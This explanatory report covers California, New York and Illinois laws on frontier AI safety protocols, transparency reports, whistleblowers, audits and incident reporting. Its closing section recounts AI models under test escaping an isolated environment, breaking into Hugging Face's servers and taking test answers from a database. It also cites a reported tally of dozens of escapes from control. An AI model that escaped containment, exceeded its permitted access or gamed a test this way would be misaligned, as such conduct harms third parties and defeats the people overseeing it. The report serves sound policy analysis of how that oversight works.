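# Regulating AI developers' safety protocols and incident reporting in federal systems

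## What are safety protocols and incident reports, and why does the level of government matter?

Governments have begun to require the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models to write safety protocols and file incident reports. A safety protocol is a company's written plan for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. An incident report is the notice a company sends to a public authority after something has gone seriously wrong. California, New York and Illinois have enacted both requirements since September 2025, and the European Union has its own version. The US Congress has worked on several drafts of a national law in 2026 but has not passed one. The US debate over AI safety is therefore also about whether Congress or state legislatures should write the rules.

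### Which models and which companies

The state laws apply only to *frontier models*, so they leave out most AI. The earliest of the three laws, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A foundation model is one that learned from a broad data set, produces general output and can adapt to many tasks. A computer that performs a billion billion operations every second would need about three years to perform 10^26.

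A *frontier developer* is a company that has trained such a model or started to. If the company and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous year, it is a *large frontier developer* and has heavier duties, including having a safety protocol. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers roughly five to eight companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

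The harms in view are disasters. SB 53 defines *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
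- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The harm must come from a "single incident", so a thousand unconnected frauds of $2 million each would not qualify, even though together they would do twice the required damage. A chatbot that gives many people bad medical advice would not qualify either, because bad advice is not on the list.

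### A promise beforehand and a notice afterward

The state laws' term for a safety protocol is "frontier AI framework". In many of the protocols that companies have published, the developer names a capability that would worry it, tests for that capability, and commits to extra safeguards if the tests find it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested from academics and policy researchers, describes how this worked at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In early 2025, Anthropic's protocol required stricter safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. In February the company reported a "substantial probability" that its next model would need these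 safeguards. In May it added them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

Anthropic picked the threshold, ran the tests and judged the results itself. SB 53 leaves all of that to the company, but requires a large frontier developer to have a protocol, publish it and follow it, or face a civil penalty. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to write a vague protocol, since it is easier to follow than a precise one. Brookings has a similar concern about the *transparency reports* that developers must publish when they release a model, and lists a drift toward boilerplate among the open questions about the law.

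Incident reports cover events that have already happened. The state laws call a reportable event a *critical safety incident*, and SB 53 recognizes four kinds. They range from injuries that follow the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls. In California, the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services. The Legislature said it requires them because authorities need timely notice of an emerging danger to respond to it.

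Bommasani and colleagues add that incident reports can reveal harms nobody anticipated, so a regulator does not have to predict every harm in advance. Reports can also expose a flaw that several companies' models share. For reporting to work, a government has to decide which events count, what a report must contain, who must file it and who can read it, and it can get any of these decisions wrong. A broad definition of an incident makes important reports hard to find among trivial ones. Some evidence on vaccine reactions suggests that compliance can be low even where reporting is mandatory. Bommasani and colleagues recommended starting with a tightly defined set of harms and widening it with experience, with mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users.

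Safety protocols and incident reports are more useful together. If a company has an incident that it promised in its protocol to prevent, that is evidence that the protocol is weak or that the company ignored it. Without the protocol, an official reading the report would have little to judge the company's conduct against.

### Why compel what companies already do?

The leading developers were writing safety protocols before any legislature required them to. The California Legislature acknowledged this in SB 53's opening findings, but passed the bill because, it said, not every developer's reporting was consistent enough or sufficient to protect the public.

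That finding reflects a gap in knowledge. A developer knows what went into a model, how it performed in internal tests and how the company's own staff use it before release, while a government knows only what the developer chooses to share. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed. The average was 47% for information about risks, 31% for what the developer did to reduce them, and 15% for the effects of the model once people were using it. Those scores are two years old, and they measure only public disclosure, not what companies may have told officials privately. Still, a government that relied on published material in 2024 lacked most of the information it would need.

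The same paper gives historical examples of what can happen when such a gap persists. Tobacco companies confirmed the harms of smoking in their own research while funding public statements that stressed doubt. ExxonMobil's researchers modeled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company called climate projections speculative. The paper does not attribute the same motives to AI companies, which would be unfair. The narrower lesson is that the people with the best evidence about a product's dangers are often the people who profit from selling it.

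Under a proposed approach called "trust but verify", governments trust developers, who understand the models best, to choose their own safety methods and explain them. People with some independence from management then verify what developers say: outside evaluators who can test a model without fear of a lawsuit, employees who can report a danger without losing their jobs, and a public office that receives incident reports. On this view, disclosure alone would not be enough, because tobacco companies managed to mislead the public even when good evidence was available.

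The approach also addresses a problem of timing. A legislature that acts early, on thin evidence, may write useless or unnecessary rules, but if it waits for strong evidence, the harm may come first. Disclosure and reporting duties let it act early while imposing only a modest burden, since they produce the evidence that later, stricter rules would need. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a follow-up by a team that includes several writers of the California report, restates this case with newer facts. Models have now found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases, risks that were largely hypothetical when California began its work.

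Some critics fear that required disclosure will expose trade secrets or security weaknesses, or that it amounts to the government compelling speech. Bommasani and colleagues reply that the industry is so far from any sensible balance that it could reveal much more with little downside, particularly as companies already hold most of the information. That is plausible for summaries of risk tests, but they offer it as a strong belief and do not measure it. Other critics fear "transparency washing", in which companies publish a great deal and change nothing. This worry applies more strongly to the law California passed, SB 53, which requires a large frontier developer to describe its approach to using outside assessors but does not require it to hire one. Ziosi also concludes that California needs to strengthen its system of evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information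 about serious incidents.

### Two levels of government and one model

In a federal system, a constitution divides lawmaking power between a national government and state or provincial governments. The US Constitution gives Congress a list of powers, including the power to regulate commerce between the states, and leaves the rest to the states. Congress and the states can both regulate many subjects. When their laws conflict, valid federal law overrides state law, which is called *preemption*. Congress can also preempt state law explicitly, by passing a statute that bars states from regulating a given subject.

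States' freedom to set stricter rules depends on whether the federal rule is a floor or a ceiling. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, a state could still require a report within three days under a federal *floor*, because states may exceed the national minimum. Under a federal *ceiling*, no state could set a deadline shorter than 15 days. A ceiling gives companies a single set of rules, and its value to the public depends on how demanding those rules are. According to Bommasani and colleagues, weaker federal regulation of tobacco preempted the states' more assertive efforts. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a single line of warning on each pack.

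SB 53 gives way wherever federal law preempts it. Under its *federal reciprocity* clause, California may also accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to its own. Just as Congress might one day restrict what California can require, the act restricts local governments. It overrides any rule on frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk that a California city or county has adopted since the start of 2025.

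For most products, the division of labor between levels of government is manageable because the product stays in one place. A county can inspect a building, and a state can control which pesticides its farmers spray. Software is harder to divide this way, because a company can train a model in California and sell access over the internet to an insurance office in Albany. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so the company may owe duties to New York even if it has no employees there. It also can't easily meet those duties for New York alone. It has one model, and a test for weapons knowledge that it runs to comply with New York's law affects customers in Texas just as much.

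Brookings argues that companies are unlikely to keep different safety practices in different states, so California's law is in effect a national one. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) draws the same conclusion about the three state laws together. Texans had no vote on any of these laws, but if only the state where a company trains its models could regulate it, New Yorkers would have no say over a model that their hospitals and banks use every day.

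### From a veto in Sacramento to drafts in Washington

The present laws grew out of a failed bill, California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and which would have required safeguards before training began. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists its most contested provisions: the ability to shut a model down completely, yearly audits by independent assessors, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to which models it targeted. He argued that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, more specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was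 used in a high-risk setting. He was open to the state acting alone, writing that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, provided that it rested on evidence.

Newsom then convened the working group that wrote the California report, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) recounts. He signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version in March 2026. The amended text follows California's closely, and the statement of purpose in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats a sentence of SB 53 almost word for word. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. At the signing, Capitol News Illinois reported, Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president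 "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling. By then Congress had begun working on AI legislation. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft in June. The FRONTIER Act, which Restrepo (2026) covers in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, followed in July. In September, senators were negotiating a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

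One recurring dispute is whether the states, Congress or both should impose these duties, and whether a federal law should let states set stricter rules. The other is which developers, models and events the duties should cover. Newsom's complaint about size was never really resolved, since SB 53 still defines the models it covers by the computing power used to train them, and the Legislature conceded in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day need a law too. It is also unclear how much harm an event must cause before a company has to report it. This became a practical question in July 2026, when OpenAI's models intruded into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

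The two disputes are hard to settle separately because any federal law that preempts state rules has to define the subject it covers. If it regulates only a few very large developers but displaces state law on AI safety in general, every model below its threshold has no safety rules from either level of government.

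## What must developers write, publish and follow under US state laws?

New York and Illinois based their laws on California's text and added to it, so the three laws share most of their wording, including the definitions of a frontier model and a catastrophic risk. Only California's SB 53 is in force; it took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, officially the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, take effect on January 1, 2027, though Illinois's main requirements start a year later. Evidence on how companies behave under these laws is therefore limited to eleven months in California.

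### What goes into a safety protocol

Every large frontier developer must write a safety protocol, publish it on its website, put it into practice and comply with it. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists ten subjects, and the protocol has to describe the company's approach to each of them:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practices into the protocol;
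2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them;
3. applying safeguards based on the results;
4. reviewing the results and the safeguards before deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using outsiders to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the protocol, and deciding when a modified model has changed enough to need new disclosures;
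7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all of this out;
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the people or systems overseeing it.

A protocol constrains a developer mostly through its thresholds, such as the one Anthropic sets for help with weapons of mass destruction. SB 53 does not set thresholds or prescribe tests, and it forbids the release of a model that does badly in testing only if the company's own protocol forbids it.

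New York and Illinois use the same ten subjects, but New York's wording is a little stricter. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the text of the March amendment, requires a protocol to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject. California and Illinois require only a description of how the company "approaches" each one. A California protocol with one vague sentence per subject would arguably comply. Ziosi lists the proper level of detail among the choices California faces in carrying out the law, but SB 53 gives no agency the power to set it by regulation.

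New York adopted this text to replace the version that the governor signed in December 2025, which called for a "safety and security protocol". Under the older wording, preserved in Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*, a large developer had to implement its protocol before deploying a frontier model and keep an unredacted copy with the date of every revision. The new document overlaps with the old protocol but puts more weight on assessing and reducing risk, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor negotiated the change with lawmakers and signed it on March 27, 2026. The change also moved the law's start from 90 days after enactment to January 1, 2027. The new text lets companies use one sufficiently detailed protocol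 for both states.

Companies must review their protocols at least once a year. Within 30 days after making a material change, they must publish the new version with a justification. None of the three laws prevents a company from weakening its protocol.

### What the public sees and what only officials see

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must give the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and whatever else it did to follow its protocol for that model. Developers may put all of this in a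 system card, a document that many already publish with a new model. Illinois also requires the risk summaries in a machine-readable format.

SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a company "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party for use. Lending it to an outside tester doesn't count. A model used only inside the company needs no report, however capable it is and however heavily the staff rely on it.

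For those models, a large frontier developer must instead send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default. In California, the company may choose another reasonable schedule by informing the Office of Emergency Services in writing. New York requires its regulator's agreement to a different schedule, and Illinois's text also refers to its agency's agreement.

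Because the clause says "any", it doesn't require a company to assess anything, and a company that made no assessments would have nothing to summarize. It would probably be violating its own protocol, which must cover internal use, but officials might not find out. The public would not, because the summaries are confidential and exempt from public records law in all three states. The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion ran on experimental versions of OpenAI's models, and the internal-use summary is the only regular report under SB 53 that would cover a model at that stage.

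Companies may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. A company that redacts must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. California assigns no official to check whether a redaction was necessary. SB 53 directs the Office of Emergency Services to review the incident reports that developers file, but it does not direct anyone to review protocols or transparency reports.

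### Employees and auditors as a check

If no agency checks the documents against the facts, the company's own staff are most likely to notice a discrepancy. California bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. The employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but the list does not include journalists. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and show the reports to officers and directors every quarter, except to an officer or director accused in the report.

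An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, recover attorney's fees and ask a court for a quick order. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have done the same without the report.

The weakness of these whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a problem is not covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer when reporting a violation of law, but a model can be dangerous even if no one has broken the law.

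Illinois and California both require an anonymous reporting channel with monthly and quarterly updates, and both open a state hotline to employees. Davis Wright Tremaine treats these as Illinois additions, but both appear in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the full act. Illinois does go further by adding its emergency management agency to the officials an employee may approach. California's protection covers dangers from any foundation model a frontier developer makes, including those below the 10^26 threshold, while Illinois's covers only frontier models. New York's act has no whistleblower section, so employees there have only the protection that other laws give them.

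Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies Illinois's law as the first state law to mandate independent audits of frontier developers. The bill passed the state House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Large frontier developers must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have access to technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings.

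The auditor receives all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes away. The audit report must describe whether the company substantially complied, explain any material deviation, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

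The auditor checks whether the company met the act's requirements on protocols and disclosure, but the act does not direct the auditor to judge whether the company's thresholds are sensible or its model is safe. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) is therefore a little generous in describing the audit requirement as a shift from documenting risk management to demonstrating that it works as intended. The company also picks and pays the auditor, which gives an auditor that hopes to keep the contract some reason to be lenient. State officials may see less than the auditor does, since the company can redact even the copy they request.

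### Where New York and Illinois go further

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Frontier developers, with most duties only for large ones | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York; exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges | The same as California |
| **Effective date** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; protocols and audits from January 1, 2028 |
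| **Supervising body** | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the attorney general |
| **Outside audit** | None | None | Yearly |
| **Rulemaking power** | Only to recognize equivalent federal reporting rules | General, including new reporting and publication duties | No general power |
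| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | The same as New York |

New York's most important addition is the new office's power to write regulations to carry out the act. The office may also consider further reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The act's examples include information about what happened after a critical safety incident and the delivery of safety protocols to the office. New York can therefore respond to a vague protocol or an unforeseen kind of danger without new legislation. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend each year that the Legislature update the definitions of the models and companies covered. Illinois's agency can likewise suggest changes to the act in an annual report.

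New York and Illinois, unlike California, require large frontier developers to register. A company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement naming its owners, its offices in the state and its contact people. A privately held company must list every owner with a stake of 5% or more. Illinois requires a new statement every year and New York every two years. Each company also pays a share of the regulator's costs, and a company that files late or leaves false information uncorrected risks a penalty of $1,000 a day. Registration doesn't show whether a model is safe, but it gives the regulator funding and a contact at each company.

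New York and Illinois also set a shorter deadline for incident reports, 72 hours compared with 15 days in California. Of the three laws, Illinois's has the strongest check on whether companies follow their own protocols, and New York's is the easiest to tighten. New York may also add such a check. A later State Senate bill would add "third party verifiers" to the RAISE Act, outsiders whom a large developer hires to verify that it complies with its own protocol.

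All three penalty clauses apply only to *large* frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that releases a model without a transparency report violates the law but faces no fine under it. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits, while California does not expressly bar them and lets covered employees sue over retaliation.

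### A promise that the company writes for itself

SB 53 lets each developer set its own safety rules and then fines developers that break them. Tyler Johnston, who founded a watchdog group called the Midas Project, told Fortune, "It's totally up to them to choose what the ..." A developer that sets strict rules and narrowly breaks them can therefore be fined, while one that follows looser rules is not, even if its practices are less safe.

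A large frontier developer can incur a penalty in four ways:

- It fails to publish or send a required document.
- It fails to report an incident.
- It departs from its own protocol.
- It makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about how it carries out its protocol.

A company has a defense to the last of these if the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. It has no such defense for departing from the protocol, so an honest mistake is still a violation, although the penalty depends on the violation's severity.

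This makes precise promises riskier for companies. Suppose one company promises to test every new model in four risk categories and rate each from one to three, and another promises to "evaluate models for relevant risks as appropriate". If both skip a test, the first has broken a promise that anyone can check, while the second can argue that the test was not appropriate. Before 2026, safety protocols were voluntary, and a company that wrote an ambitious one knew it risked only embarrassment if it failed to follow it. SB 53 may have given some companies a reason to be less ambitious.

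The strength of that reason depends partly on the penalties, which are small. For the smallest company that counts as large, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue. The act doesn't explain how to count violations. If a company released three models without ratings in any of four promised categories, an attorney general might count three violations or twelve, for a maximum of $3 million or $12 million in California. Under the New York and Illinois scales, the maximum would be $7 million or $34 million. These sums are unlikely to decide what a company with billions in revenue writes in its protocol. Bad publicity and the prospect of a prosecutor quoting the protocol in a larger case probably matter more.

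Developers also have reasons to promise a lot. A detailed protocol reassures customers and employees, and it can satisfy several regulators at once. From 2027, a thin one may fail New York's "in detail" requirement. Illinois's auditors could encourage either approach. They can criticize a protocol that skips one of the ten subjects, but they will also find it easier to certify compliance with a modest promise than a demanding one.

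### Compliance since January 2026

The best-documented compliance disputes are between OpenAI and the Midas Project. In February 2026 the group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without extra safeguards, which were required only if the model could work autonomously enough. Fortune (2026) reported that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode summarized OpenAI's reply as a claim that its own criteria were ambiguous, and that he disagreed. The Midas Project responded that OpenAI should have clarified unclear rules before the release. Whether or not OpenAI violated the law, the dispute shows that a company can benefit from ambiguity in a protocol it wrote.

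In May, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a new and more specific document, to meet its legal obligations. It has risk tiers for four categories: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the company committed to assessing each new model in every category and assigning it a tier from one to three, with safeguards to match. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards mentioned the tiers or had sections for the four categories. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times in 2026.

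OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It added that the new document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements. On its website, OpenAI similarly describes the new framework as applying relevant parts of the existing approach to specific regulatory obligations.

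That reply is fairly persuasive for cyber offense. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability, explains what that means and describes stronger protections against misuse. This is more informative than a tier number alone. The reply is much less persuasive for loss of control because, as the Midas Project points out, the Preparedness Framework has no such category. If OpenAI did not assess that risk, it seems to have departed from its published protocol. If it did, SB 53 required it to summarize the assessment in its transparency report.

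In its defense, OpenAI could argue that other safety tests in the system cards amount to a loss-of-control assessment under another name. It could also argue that parts of the new framework go beyond what California can enforce. For instance, SB 53 defines a safety protocol as a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and its definition of catastrophic risk does not include harmful manipulation. A court would have to decide whether a company is liable for breaking a promise that the law did not require. Fortune found the missing tiers in public documents, so that part of the allegation is solid, but the claim that OpenAI broke the law is still unproven.

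California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face intrusion, subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30, and sued the company on November 16. The subpoena announcement, the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), said the office was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California laws. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, not the penalty clause of SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it strictly controlled and constantly oversaw its experiments, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped the testing environment.

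Suing under older laws makes sense even though SB 53 also prohibits misleading safety statements, because SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking court orders to stop the alleged practices, the return of improperly obtained money, any profits from the violations, and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. SB 53 leaves such remedies intact because its duties apply in addition to those under other laws.

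According to Xinhua, the state also alleges in the complaint that OpenAI told investigators its agents had escaped its control more than 80 times in tests, and that the company had made only 27 of those cases public. The case is contested, but if the state's numbers are right, the public knew of at most about a third of the incidents, though SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to disclose any of them.

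Official statistics won't fill the gap soon. The Office of Emergency Services' first annual report on critical safety incidents is due on January 1, 2027, as is the attorney general's first annual report on whistleblower reports. Both must be anonymized and aggregated, so they might not identify the companies involved.

SB 53 does not require a company to show any outsider the unredacted version of a document. No state law will require this of a large frontier developer until Illinois's audits begin in 2028, so for now readers have to take the published risk summaries largely on trust.

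## Which incidents must be reported, and did the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion count?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. California's SB 53 already required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but state officials concluded that this one did not qualify. Their conclusion depends on a definition shared by California, New York and Illinois, most of which applies only after an injury or a disaster.

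### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The three laws define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena point out in their Lawfare article *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). An event has to fit one of four categories:

| Category | What happens | Actual harm required? |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised weights | Someone accesses, changes or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorization | Yes, a death or bodily injury |
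| Catastrophe | A catastrophic risk materializes | Yes, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| Loss of control | A frontier model escapes control | Yes, a death or bodily injury |
| Deception | A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | No, but the event must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" and must not occur in an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior |

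In the compromised-weights and loss-of-control categories, an injury as minor as a broken wrist is enough harm, but property damage of any amount is not. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in the country, these laws would not require the developer to report the theft unless someone was hurt. A model that escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million of data would not meet the definition either, unless it had also deceived the developer. In New York and Illinois, a fall in a company's share price does not count toward the $1 billion threshold.

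Arnold and Llerena object that a government would learn little from a report about mass casualties. The categories that require harm still have some use, because without a report, an official who hears of a single injury at a laboratory might never learn that an AI model caused it. But the objection is hard to answer for a disaster on the scale of the catastrophe category.

Every frontier developer, large or small, must report incidents, although the smaller ones face no fine for failing to do so. California and Illinois also encourage, but do not require, reports about less powerful foundation models.

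### When the clock starts

In all three states, a developer that discovers an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. This can be the police or a public safety agency, and need not be the office that handles ordinary reports. For other incidents, California allows 15 days, and New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

The states also count the reporting deadline from different moments. California counts from when the developer discovers the incident. The state's reporting section, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, doesn't specify whether discovery means noticing the event or recognizing that it meets the definition. The two moments will usually be close together for an injury, but they could be weeks apart for deception, because engineers may need that long to work out why a log looks wrong.

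In Illinois, the reporting period begins when the developer learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred, so a company can't gain time by delaying its own conclusion. New York's law joins the same test with "or" to a second one, the developer's "determination" that an incident has occurred. The sensible reading is that the period begins at whichever comes first, since the reasonable-belief test would otherwise accomplish little. A company's lawyers could argue that the text lets the company use either, and New York's new office could settle the point by regulation.

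Suppose a developer learns at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, that a model it had lost control of has injured a laboratory technician. All three laws will be in force by then. Illinois's later start date, January 1, 2028, applies to safety protocols and audits but not to incident reports.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What starts the clock** | Discovery of the incident | A determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | Facts supporting a reasonable belief |
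| **Ordinary deadline** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Report due in the example** | Tuesday, March 16 | Thursday, March 4, 9 a.m. | Thursday, March 4, 9 a.m. |
| **Alert due if anyone is still in imminent danger** | Tuesday, March 2, 9 a.m. | Tuesday, March 2, 9 a.m. | Tuesday, March 2, 9 a.m. |
| **Who receives the ordinary report** | Office of Emergency Services | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |

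California, where several of the leading developers have their headquarters, could receive the report 12 days after New York and Illinois do. Those two states may pass a report on to other authorities but don't have to.

In a deception case, it is harder to tell when the reporting clock starts. Suppose that engineers find altered activity logs on March 1 and conclude on March 10 that a model altered them to avoid monitoring. If the clock starts on March 10, the report is due in New York and Illinois on March 13 and in California on March 25. But if the facts available on March 1 already supported a reasonable belief, the Illinois deadline passed on March 4.

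No reporting deadline starts while the developer is unaware of the incident, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time than one that watches its models closely. The main safeguard against this is the safety protocol, which must describe how a large frontier developer identifies critical safety incidents. A company that ignores that part of its protocol can be liable.

### What a report contains and who can read it

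A report can be short. It must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. All three states' reporting systems also have a place to indicate whether the incident involved internal use of a model, although Illinois doesn't list this as mandatory. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

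The states do not require the developer to explain what caused the incident, which safeguards failed or what it has changed since. Arnold and Llerena point out that a minimal report on the Hugging Face intrusion would leave open how hard it was to get out of the test environment, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether anything similar had happened before. An official would need this information to judge whether the event was a fluke or a warning, but SB 53's reporting section does not give the Office of Emergency Services the power to demand it.

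The requirement to give reasons may also discourage borderline reports. To file under the deception category, a company has to state in writing that its model has demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. California's reporting section doesn't prevent the attorney general from using that statement against the company. If the company decides that the event doesn't qualify, it files nothing, and officials may never learn that it considered reporting.

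In California, developers and members of the public report incidents through an online portal run by the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Both can file confidentially, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office must review developers' reports and may review those from the public.

Incident reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and researchers have no right to obtain them. Cal OES and the state attorney general may send them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. Illinois has nearly the same rules. New York also exempts the reports from public disclosure, but its office has more discretion to share them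 with other governmental entities and must consider sending them to the state attorney general.

None of these reporting rules requires a developer to tell the victim. If one company's model breaks into another company's servers, the victim has to detect the intrusion itself or hope the developer discloses it voluntarily. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* contrasts this with California's data breach law, which requires a hacked company to disclose the breach.

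The public will see only annual summaries of anonymized, aggregated data. Cal OES's first summary is due to the Legislature and the governor on January 1, 2027. New York's first is due a year later, and Illinois's by January 1, 2029. If companies read the definition as narrowly as California's officials did in August 2026, the first summary may contain few incidents or none.

The route would change if Congress or a federal agency created an equivalent reporting rule and the states accepted it under their federal reciprocity clauses. New York would still get a copy of each report at the same time as the federal authorities, but California's clause does not require one. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois would accept a federal rule only if it also required outside audits at least as rigorous as the state's own.

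### The Hugging Face intrusion

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent, a model that pursues a goal over many steps without supervision, had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the intrusion. The company had been testing internally how well they could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off the filters that normally block such activity, to measure the models' full ability, and had placed them in an isolated environment with no direct internet access.

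The models reached the internet anyway, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke into its systems and took the answers from a production database. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or to break into another company's servers.

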